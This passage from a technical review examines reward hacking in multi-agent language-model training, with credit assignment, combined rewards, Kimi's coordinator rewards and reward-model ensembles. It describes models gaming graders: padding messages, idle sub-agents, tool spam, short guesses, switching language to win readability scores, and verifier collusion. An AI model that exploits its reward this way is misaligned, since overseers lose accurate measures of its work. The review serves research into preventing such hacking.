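If a complete travel plan scores 2.1 and the same plan without restaurants scores 1.2, the restaurant agent receives 0.9. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's action, so changing that action changes the agent's reward Dᵢ and the team score G by the same amount. Difference rewards are therefore factored. They are also usually less noisy than the shared score, because much of the teammates' influence appears in both terms and cancels. Wolpert and Tumer call this version the wonderful life utility because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

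Running every task again without each agent is expensive. COMA, the method that *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced, avoids the reruns by training one central critic to predict the team's result Q from the joint action. It compares the agent's action with the average over everything the agent might have done, while its teammates' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed:

Aᵢ(a) = Q(a) − Σ πᵢ(b) · Q(b, a₋ᵢ), summed over agent i's possible actions b.

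Suppose an agent suggests a museum 70% of the time, with a predicted team result of 2.1, and a shopping centre 30% of the time, with a predicted result of 1.1. The average is 1.8, so the museum gets an advantage of 0.3 and the shopping centre −0.7. Weighted by how often the agent picks each option, the advantages sum to zero. In general, COMA's subtraction of the average makes training less noisy without changing the expected policy update.

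A language model can write far too many different messages to average over, so teams of language models need other ways to estimate each agent's contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent, keeps the others fixed and scores the result. Removing the agent that writes the final answer would leave nothing to score, so that agent's reward combines team and solo performance instead. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) goes back to one point in the conversation, samples alternative messages there and continues the conversation from each one to the end.

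*COSAC* (2026) fits a model that splits the team's reward among the agents without extra scoring. A simple split can miss contributions that depend on how agents act together. In an exclusive-or game, for example, the team succeeds only if exactly one of two agents acts. If each acts half the time, acting makes no difference to the average score, so a model that treats the agents separately gives neither any credit. *COSAC* uses this game to test whether adding features for pairs of agents solves the problem.

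### What happens to the reward model's errors

All of this assumes that G is the intended objective. With a learned score, training sees G + e, where e is the reward model's error. Agent i's difference reward becomes

[G(with i) − G(without i)] + [e(with i) − e(without i)].

Error that agent i does not affect is the same in both terms and cancels, but error that agent i causes remains. Suppose a grader adds 0.3 whenever a discussion contains a tidy plan, and agent 1 always writes the plan. Under a shared reward, all three agents receive the extra 0.3, and training reinforces whatever agents 2 and 3 were doing. Counterfactual credit removes the 0.3 from their rewards, but agent 1 still receives all of it. Agent 1 may also learn to exploit the grader faster, because its reward is less noisy than under a shared reward.

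Errors that depend on several agents are harder to predict. If the grader accepts a false claim only when one agent makes it and another confirms it, removing either agent removes the error, so both receive full credit for it. If either agent alone is enough for the grader to accept the claim, removing one changes nothing, so neither receives any credit. The team then has no incentive to exploit the error further or to stop. Shapley credit, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team, would give each agent half the credit in both cases. Calculating it exactly for eight agents requires scores for all 256 possible subteams, while removing one agent at a time requires nine scores.

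Subtraction may even increase random error. If e has variance σ² in each term and the two errors have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above one half. The correlation could easily be lower, because a discussion with one participant missing may look quite unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

With a learned reward model, the difference reward is factored with respect to the model's score, G + e, rather than the true score, G. Any change by one agent that raises the model's score still raises that agent's reward by the same amount, even if it makes the team's work worse. Counterfactual credit changes which agents learn an exploit and how quickly, but it still rewards them for using it.

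### Park's experiment

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Andrew Park, is the one direct test of whether reward hacking depends on how a flawed score is divided among agents. Park trained teams of three Llama-3.1-8B models to solve programming problems. The agents discussed each problem for up to eight turns in a channel that their instructions described as private. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the discussion and the submitted code and gave a grade between 0 and 1. This grade was the flawed score and the agents' only reward, and the grader never saw the tests.

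Park compared three rules for setting each agent's reward. Under the shared rule, every agent received the team's grade. Under counterfactual credit, each agent received the team's grade minus the grade the team got after Park's program redrew that agent's contribution. Under the per-agent rule, the grader also marked each agent individually, and those marks became the rewards. A single agent served as a comparison. Each condition had five training runs of 240 steps on a pool of 200 tasks, followed by evaluation on 50 held-out tasks. The table gives means and standard errors over the five runs.

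| Reward rule | True pass rate | Grade | Grade minus pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared grade | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Team, per-agent grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

Counterfactual credit produced a clearly smaller gap than the other two team rules, by about 2.6 standard errors against the shared grade and about 4 against per-agent grades. The evidence is much weaker for a difference from one agent (1.4 standard errors) and for a gain in true pass rate over the shared grade (1.5). Between steps 120 and 240, the gap shrank by 0.07 under counterfactual credit and by 0.06 under per-agent grades, so the difference between those two rules barely changed, although Park reports that the effect grew with training.

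The small gap under counterfactual credit shows only that the grader and the tests agree on average, which is a much weaker result than Park's conclusion that they nearly agree. A grader that gave 0.63 to every program would produce the same gap for a team with a pass rate of 0.60. The actual grader was not far from this. Across all conditions, it gave an average of 0.73 to code that passed and 0.61 to code that failed. It gave failing code at least half marks on 40.5% of all tasks, but gave passing code less than half marks on only 1.3%. One program was supposed to count every occurrence of a string, including overlapping ones. It missed the overlaps and still received 0.8. The grader's comments on failing work often praised the discussion and the "peer review".

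The derivation above implies that an agent that impresses the grader with polished talk should still receive credit for it, so the result is better than expected. Redundancy may explain this. If polished talk from any of the three agents is enough to impress the grader, redrawing one agent's messages barely changes the grade, and no agent receives much credit for polish. Correct code may depend more on a particular contribution. Park did not test this explanation, and it would fail for a grader that responds to the amount of polish.

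It is also unclear how closely Park's rule follows COMA. The paper describes the counterfactual reward as multiplying an advantage that the whole team shares. Taken literally, this gives the wrong sign in some cases. If an agent's contribution lowered the team's grade, and that grade was below the group's average, both factors are negative, so their product is positive and training would reinforce the contribution.

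Park tested for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with an untrained copy. The teams' grades changed by at most 0.03, which Park interprets as evidence of little free-riding. But replacing an idle agent would also have barely changed the grades, so the test cannot show whether agents were free-riding. The experiment used only one pair of models and one kind of task, and counterfactual credit required three extra grades for every discussion. The result is promising and deserves a larger replication, but it gives no reason to expect counterfactual credit to make a weak grader safe.

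### One reward model for each agent

Park's per-agent grades did badly, but other researchers have succeeded with separate rewards learned from comparisons. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* that when one agent makes a good move and another makes a bad one, the two can cancel out, so a judge of their joint behaviour can't clearly rank the result. They had a language model rank situations from each agent's point of view and trained a separate scoring function for each role. An agent's reward is the change in its score from one step to the next, which tends towards zero when the language model's rankings are inconsistent. Agents trained this way learned faster and earned higher returns than agents with hand-written individual rewards.

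The prompt tells the language model to assume the teammate will make the best possible move. This stops agents from learning to compensate for a lazy partner, but the reward may be misleading when the partner makes mistakes.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* proposes MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own teacher. The teacher compares short stretches of behaviour and picks the one in which its agent contributed more. MAGPIE fits a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each teacher's choices and trains the whole team on the sum of the models' scores. An agent that raises its own score by 3 and lowers a teammate's by 5 therefore receives a reward of −2. Summing removes the conflict in the hotel example if the models are accurate.

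The proof that MAGPIE reaches a Nash equilibrium needs strong assumptions about the teachers. A teacher must prefer an agent's new behaviour exactly when it raises the team's true return. This comes close to assuming factoredness at the outset. The proof also requires that the harm to teammates' rewards is always smaller than the agent's own gain. Where a preferred stretch of behaviour appears to lower the team's total, MAGPIE adds a penalty to the reward model's training loss:

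0.02 × max(0, total for the rejected stretch − total for the preferred stretch).

If the preferred stretch has a total of 8 and the rejected one 10, the penalty is 0.04. The penalty acts on the reward models, so it doesn't directly stop agents from being selfish. Training can reduce it by raising the models' scores for the behaviour the teacher preferred, until the total agrees with the teacher. This corrects the total if the teacher was right, but if the teacher overlooked harm to the rest of the team, the total no longer reflects that harm.

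On three simple movement and communication tasks, MAGPIE performed almost as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward, and on a simulated phone production line it performed equally well. The teachers were programs with hand-written rules for each role. These rules took teamwork into account and, in one task, penalised collisions. They matched the true objective much better than Park's grader did, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

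Summing reward models also sums their errors. Suppose each of the n models is off by at most ε at every step, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The total reward is then off by at most nε/(1 − γ), and an agent that changes only its own policy can gain at most twice that, or 2nε/(1 − γ). With three agents and γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, this limit is 600ε, so an error of 0.01 per step could let an agent gain up to 6.

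### Adding up different rewards

The members of a reward-model ensemble all estimate the same objective, so averaging four of them halves the size of their independent errors. A sum of reward models that measure different things is not an ensemble, and adding four of them makes the independent error twice as large as a single model's. If two ensemble members score the same answer 1 and 0, at least one of them is wrong. But if a correctness reward gives an answer 1 and a brevity reward gives it 0, both may be right, because the answer may be correct and long.

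Sums of this kind can fail because GRPO gives more influence to rewards that vary more, whatever their importance. The evidence comes from training one language model at a time. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the final advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, they trained a model to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

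Ichihara and colleagues proposed normalising each reward separately before adding them, so that each has equal influence. This helped with translation, but it does not help when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Li and colleagues showed this in the study of correctness and brevity that produced the eight-token wrong answer.

Their proof uses a model with a choice between two kinds of answer. Careful answers and short guesses each have the same probability, η, of being both correct and short. In the remaining cases, a guess always earns the brevity reward alone, while a careful answer earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. A combination rule is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged. If f is such a rule and one success counts for more than none, a guess earns on average

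(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · (f(one success) − f(no success))

more than a careful answer. This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1, so guesses earn more even if careful answers are nearly always correct. Li and colleagues proved that GRPO's average update then leads to guessing from any starting point, including one where the model gives careful answers 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time. The proof ignores sampling noise and treats each kind of answer as a single action, so it explains the direction of training better than its speed.

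GRPO can cancel the effect of giving brevity a smaller weight, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one of them is short, the short answer gets the same advantage whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1. Li and colleagues proposed a gate that rewards brevity only if the answer is correct. With their settings, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on math problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of four attempts.

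| Training reward | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 0.220 | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
| Separately normalised rewards | 0.217 | 9 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 |

Using the smaller of the two rewards also requires an answer to be both correct and short, but it failed, probably because long correct answers received no reward. The model initially wrote long answers, so lucky guesses were the easiest way to get a reward. The gate avoids this by giving long correct answers half the reward. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gate lowered pass@4 by about five points and made answers 44% shorter.

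The gate depends on choosing the right reward to trust. Li and colleagues trained the model briefly on each reward alone and chose the one that moved it least from its starting behaviour, on the theory that exploits require large changes. This picked correctness every time, but correctness was measured with reference answers and program tests. If the trusted reward were a learned model that accepted nonsense, the gate would give a bonus for short nonsense. The selection method would not necessarily prevent this, because a reward that causes little movement can still be inaccurate.

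With several agents, it also matters whether developers combine the objectives before or after calculating each agent's credit. Suppose an agent makes a team of delivery robots faster by 2 points and less safe by 2 points. If the developers add the objectives first, the two effects cancel and the agent's counterfactual credit is zero. Xia and Herrmann calculate credit separately for each objective, which keeps both effects visible. In their experiments with simulated particles, agents also learned how much weight to put on each objective, guided by the effect on the team's overall score. This improved the trade-offs between objectives, but the rewards in these experiments were written by hand, not learned.

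### Kimi's reward for a coordinator

The best-documented large system that combines different team rewards is the agent swarm in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on its language model. A coordinator divides each task among sub-agents that work in parallel. The report notes that a correct or incorrect final answer does not show which sub-agents did their jobs. The developers avoided most of this credit-assignment problem by training only the coordinator. The sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and training treats their outputs as observations.

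The coordinator's reward is

λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the coordinator solved the task. On its own, it tended to produce what the developers call serial collapse, in which the coordinator does everything itself and never learns to delegate. They therefore added r_parallel, which rewards creating sub-agents. This can lead to spurious parallelism, where the coordinator starts many sub-agents without dividing the work meaningfully. The remaining term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. A coordinator could presumably still earn both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks.

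The developers dealt with this by gradually reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the task result counts at the end. They also measured the length of a run in critical steps, which add the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. Extra sub-agents therefore bring no benefit unless they shorten the longest branch. If the coordinator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 4 and 4, the stage is 11 critical steps long. Dividing the same work evenly, with 6 steps for each sub-agent, shortens it to 7.

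Unlike a gate, phasing out the bonuses helps only if, late in training, the policy still produces good behaviour often enough for the task reward to reinforce it. A model that has already collapsed into eight-token guesses might not recover. The approach seems to have worked for Kimi. On broad search tasks, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the bonuses or their removal contributed. The report does not give the schedule for reducing the bonus weights, and Kimi's announcement says only that training encourages parallel work early on and gradually shifts towards task success.

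Zhang's survey describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup over a single agent, but Moonshot's documents call it an instantiation reward. The difference matters for reward hacking because idle sub-agents can earn a reward for being created even though they don't make the team faster.

### Five ways for teams to exploit a reward

Zhang's survey lists five kinds of reward hacking that recur in teams of language models. It collects reports from other work and does not measure how common each kind is.

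| Failure | What happens | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | A coordinator starts sub-agents that do no useful work, to earn a bonus for parallel work | Rewards for finished subtasks; counting critical steps |
| Free-riding | An agent contributes little but receives the full shared reward | Shapley credit; separate normalisation for each agent |
| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge scores the messages | Rewards for resolving a debate, whatever its length |
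| Tool spam | Agents make needless tool calls because successful calls earn a reward | Paying for tool calls only when the task succeeds |
| Verifier collusion | A policy and a verifier from the same model family drift together, until the verifier's score carries no information | Mostly tests that detect the drift |

Free-riding comes from how a score is divided, and counterfactual or Shapley credit is a natural response. Pseudo-parallelism and tool spam come from bonuses that dilute the score. The countermeasure for tool spam is in effect Li and colleagues' gate. A gate might also have helped in the Diplomacy experiment by rewarding messages only in games where the agent gained territory.

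Such bonuses are common, and developers have little guidance on how large to make them. Zhang found no method in the collection that adjusts the weights of combined rewards automatically during training. Reported improvements over baselines tended to be smaller for methods with many added rewards than for methods with few. Zhang suggests that each added reward may give agents something else to exploit, but treats this as a hypothesis because the methods used different tasks and baselines.

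Communication padding and verifier collusion make the team score itself wrong. A judge that scores long messages higher will overrate a padded discussion however the developers divide the score among the agents, and a gate that relies on that judge will let padded work through.

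## How a reward-model ensemble scores behaviour

A reward-model ensemble scores the same behaviour with several separately trained reward models, typically three to five. Developers combine the scores into one number for the agents to maximise. Using several models helps because one model's mistake may not be shared by the others. If one model overrates long messages and another gives the same padded discussion a low score, the gap is a sign that the high score may be wrong. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and they either trained a single language model or selected among its outputs.

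### How members come to differ

Identical reward models would always give the same scores, so developers have to make the members differ. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small reward head that outputs one number. They then fine-tune the model on comparisons. The way to add another member with the least compute is to repeat the fine-tuning with a new random seed, which changes the head's starting values and the order of the comparisons. Repeating the pretraining with a new seed makes the members differ more but takes far more compute.

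Developers can also vary the data. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained five reward models, each on a random 90% of a set of human preferences. Any two members shared most of their data, and the standard deviation of the five models' predicted probabilities averaged only about 0.04. Yet the ensemble got a third of the test comparisons wrong, probably in part because the human labels were inconsistent. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) fits each member to a different part of the data and uses the lowest estimate. However, a member trained on less data is usually less accurate. Members can also have different architectures or come from different pretrained models, which changes what they have learned before they see any comparisons.

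Developers treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty for a simple reason. Where the comparisons settle how good an output is, all members learn roughly the same score. Where the data are thin, each score depends on accidents of training, and the scores spread out. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes the assumption behind this as a formula:

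average size of the reward error ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ).

Here σₘ is the spread of an ensemble's estimates, σₕ is the spread of human ratings, and f increases with both. Singha's ensemble estimates long-run value instead of reward, and simulated annotators supply the ratings. In single-agent tests, discounting uncertain rewards cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The assumption is strong because it requires the error to be small whenever the ensemble members and the annotators agree, and models trained on the same comparisons can agree on a mistake.

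Evidence on whether disagreement tracks error is mixed. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that in a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, labelling the comparisons on which an ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than labelling random ones. But *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that disagreement was the best way to choose comparisons in simulated mazes. In one maze, training with 15 comparisons came close to training on the true reward. That reward depended only on the distance to a goal, which is much easier to learn than the quality of a summary.

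### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, Rₖ that k reward models give to one output:

- mean: M = (R₁ + … + Rₖ) / k
- worst case: the smallest of R₁, …, Rₖ
- uncertainty-weighted: M − λ · V, where V = ((R₁ − M)² + … + (Rₖ − M)²) / k

V is the variance of the scores, and λ sets the price of disagreement. Suppose three reward models score two outputs, A and B.

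| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 4, 4, 4 | 9, 8, 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 6 |
| Minimum | 4 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 12.67 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 4 | −0.33 |

B scores higher on the mean, while A scores higher on the minimum and on the uncertainty-weighted score. Choosing A avoids an exploit if B is polished but useless and two members have overrated it, but it discards the better output if the third member is the faulty one. These cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so a conservative objective rejects some good outputs to guard against bad ones.

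The minimum has no setting to tune, but it will be too low if even one member scores good work too low. The uncertainty-weighted score depends on λ, and in this example A ranks above B only if λ is above about 0.16. The ranking also depends on the scale of the scores, because variance is in squared units. Dividing every score by 10 leaves each member's ranking unchanged, but with λ still at 0.5, B ranks above A, with 0.54 to A's 0.40. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem.

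Penalising variance can also lower an output's combined score because one member scored it highly. An output with scores of 10, 4 and 4 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 8, so its combined score is 2. That is less than A's 4, even though no member scores the output lower than A.

The Bradley-Terry formula also allows each member to add its own constant to all its scores for a task. If one member scores everything ten points lower than the others, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the ensemble will in effect be a single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls every member's scores towards a common centre.

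### The experiments of Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators disagree at roughly that rate.

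They then trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the fine-tuning seed. In the main experiments, each proxy had 44 million parameters. They optimised the policy against single proxies and the ensemble, with best-of-K selection using up to 12,500 draws (a KL divergence of about 8.4) and with 3,000 steps of PPO. They scored the results with the gold model.

With best-of-K selection, all three ensemble scores (the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score) raised final performance by about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by as much as 70–75% when some labels were flipped. The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score showed no overoptimisation with clean or flipped labels, even at the largest K. The mean overoptimised when labels were flipped, because one member that scores an output far too highly can still raise the average.

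PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point, and the conservative scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Preventing it completely also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The variance penalty seems to have worked by discouraging outputs that some members overrated, which the policy had moved towards when it optimised the mean. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score.

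Ensembles helped most with noisy labels, even though all five members learned from the same flipped labels and averaging cannot remove errors in shared data. This is probably because noise made each member's scores depend more on its seed. The variance between members did start much higher with noisy labels. But random flips are also a kind of error that suits ensembles. Human annotators make patterned mistakes, such as favouring longer answers, and all five models can learn the same pattern.

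Adding a fourth member to a three-member ensemble improved results noticeably, while adding a fifth helped little. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger, at 1.3 billion parameters, or were trained on more data. Coste and colleagues kept the reward models fixed during training and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers retrain the reward models on new behaviour.

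### Why pretraining seeds matter

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that did not.

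The table shows the percentage of prompts on which an output chosen by best-of-K selection with the mean score beat an ordinary output from the same policy, as scored by a larger reward model. K was 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and 32 for replies by a digital assistant.

| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
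| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds scored 1.4 to 2.6 points higher than a single model, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds scored 2.5 to 5.8 points higher. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries, and slightly better on the assistant task. An ensemble can therefore substitute for a larger reward model, though the total number of parameters is similar.

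Most of this gain came from averaging the reward models' scores, and little came from scoring outputs more conservatively when the models disagreed. For the largest reward models with different pretraining, the win rate on summaries was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus the standard deviation and 88.3% with the minimum. Choosing among 64 outputs puts much less pressure on a reward model than choosing among 12,500, which may be why the mean worked better here than it did for Coste and colleagues. However, subtracting the standard deviation gave no consistent advantage in reinforcement learning either.

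Reinforcement learning also showed the limits of ensembles. On the assistant task with the smallest reward models, the researchers lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The evaluator's average score for policies trained on a single model fell from 1.03 to −0.35, compared with a fall from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with shared pretraining and from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining. All three overoptimised, but different pretraining prevented most of the damage. A separate evaluator that had not learned from the same preferences detected more reward hacking than the main one, so the main results may understate the problem somewhat.

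To see why pretraining mattered so much, the researchers used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored its picks with the others. At the largest size, the picks averaged 2.88 from the model that chose them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The average score thus dropped less than half as much with the same pretraining as with different pretraining. At 770 million parameters, it dropped less than a third as much.

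Pretraining largely determines which text features a model can recognise, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which ones to reward. Ensemble members that start from the same features are likely to misjudge unfamiliar text in the same way. The five pretraining runs also used different samples of text, so their advantage did not come from random starting values alone. Even these members agreed in giving some bad outputs high scores, and ensembling did not remove those exploits.

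Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model five times. Building ensemble members on existing models from different companies would be much cheaper, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this.

### Cheaper ensembles

Ensembles often increase the compute needed for training or scoring, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes, and teams of agents increase it further. Counterfactual credit for a team of eight needs nine scores, so an ensemble of five separate reward models takes 45 model runs. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the compute ensembles need, again with a single policy.

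| Version | What differs between members | Training | Scoring one output | Measures uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | Everything the models learn | Five pretraining runs, five fine-tunings | Five model runs | Yes |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Reward head and data order | Five fine-tunings | Five model runs | Yes |
| LoRA ensemble | Small added matrices | Training of a few percent of the parameters | Five runs, with one main model in memory | Yes |
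| Several heads | Last layer | One fine-tuning | One run | Yes |
| Bayesian reward model | One model with a range of plausible weights | One fine-tuning and an estimate of the range | One run and a gradient | Yes |
| Weight averaging | Nothing, after the models are merged | Several fine-tunings | One run | No |

The simplest shortcut is to put several reward heads on one shared model. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used three heads and took the lowest score. A policy trained on that score with PPO reached about the same gold reward as one trained on three separate models, while a policy trained on a single ordinary reward model overoptimised. The heads share nearly all their features, so the earlier results on pretraining give reason to doubt that they would always differ enough. Other work found only limited gains from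 ensembles of last layers in best-of-K selection.

With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the members of an ensemble share a model's fixed weights W. Each member learns only two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA as its weights. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike for their disagreement to be useful. As the policy trained, the disagreement rose quickly and then stopped distinguishing good outputs from overoptimised ones.

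Zhai and colleagues therefore stacked the members' A matrices into one large matrix and rewarded the ensemble for making its rows point in different directions. Disagreement among the members then rose gradually throughout training. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the method trained only 1.25% of the parameters, and five members predicted preferences with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. Policies trained on the ensemble's mean reward still overoptimised. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation stopped the resulting decline, though Zhai and colleagues warn that it can also suppress good outputs that are slightly unusual.

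A Bayesian reward model estimates uncertainty without separate ensemble members. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues trained one LoRA reward model and then measured how sharply its training loss rises when its weights change. If a weight can change a lot without raising the loss much, its value is uncertain. The method converts this uncertainty into a variance Λ for each score and subtracts k · √Λ or k · Λ from the score, where k sets the strength of the penalty.

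In the paper's example of what such a penalty should catch, an overoptimised policy was asked for a company that gives back to its community and produced repeated phrases about integrity and quality. The proxy scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. In best-of-K selection, the penalty worked considerably better than a single reward model. Yang and colleagues also applied the penalty to each member of an ensemble, but their combined formula averages the members' own variances and ignores the spread between their scores. Scores of 9, 8 and 1 would therefore incur no larger penalty than scores of 6, 6 and 6 if the members' variances were the same in both cases.

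Weight averaging combines several trained reward models into one by averaging their parameters. Scoring then takes no more compute than with a single model, and *PIRA* (2025) credits the method with greater stability on unfamiliar data. But the merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The method also generally requires models that started from the same pretrained weights, which rules out variety in pretraining, the most useful kind.

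### Later revisions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed how training uses the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds uncertainty into policy training and can obtain it from an ensemble or by prompting language models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards and derives the conservative score from a general principle. In one version, an imagined opponent can make low rewards more likely but pays for the change through a KL penalty with price τ. The standard solution to this problem is

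cautious score = −τ · log(average of e^(−reward/τ)).

If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, this formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. With τ = 1, that is the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5. As τ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward, so the formula connects the two conservative scores that Coste and colleagues treated as alternatives. It also works better on small ensembles. With τ = 1 and the three scores of output B treated as equally likely, it gives 2.10, while the uncertainty-weighted score is −0.33, which is lower than every member's score.

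*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. The researchers trained a language model on math problems with eight simulated judges, each of which gave 1 point to an answer that matched its own target and 0 to any other. Depending on the experiment, six, three or one of the judges had the correct target, and the model was not told which. Using the minimum of the judges' scores, or their mean minus the standard deviation, worked less well than the researchers' own method, which draws several answers, takes each judge's best score among them and averages those scores across the judges.

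The formulas show why the conservative scores did poorly. If even one judge has the wrong target, the correct answer's minimum score is 0, the same as for nonsense. With three correct judges, the correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so its penalised score, the mean minus the standard deviation, is −0.11. An answer that no judge accepts scores 0, so the penalised score ranks it above the correct one. These judges were much less reliable than most reward models, and they disagreed about every correct answer. The experiment shows how conservative scores fail when disagreement is common even on good work, but it is weaker evidence about ensembles whose members are usually right.

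GX-Chen and colleagues' method encourages the policy to spread its answers across the judges' targets, including wrong ones. This is useful if someone can check several answers later, but less useful if the first answer has to be right.

### Ensembles with several agents

No published experiment appears to have trained a team of agents on the combined score of a reward-model ensemble. MAGPIE, the method in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, uses several reward models, but each scores a different agent's contribution. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) uses an ensemble to guide exploration in multi-agent games, so it does not test an ensemble of learned rewards. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two players on a reward ensemble's disagreement. One player writes responses to compare with the other's, and the second player learns to avoid responses on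 which the ensemble is easy to exploit. The game is meant to align one model's responses, and the players do not share a task.

Anyone who applies the single-policy results to a team therefore assumes, among other things, that the reward models will disagree more when a combination of actions is bad. If the models were trained only on separate answers, they may all give a high score to a false claim that a second agent confirms, and their disagreement would not reveal the error.

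The ensemble also has to withstand more optimisation when there are several agents. Five independent agents that each drift by a KL divergence of 8.4 have a joint divergence of 42. Coste and colleagues found that the conservative scores worked without a KL penalty in best-of-K sampling, but their results stop at a divergence of 8.4.

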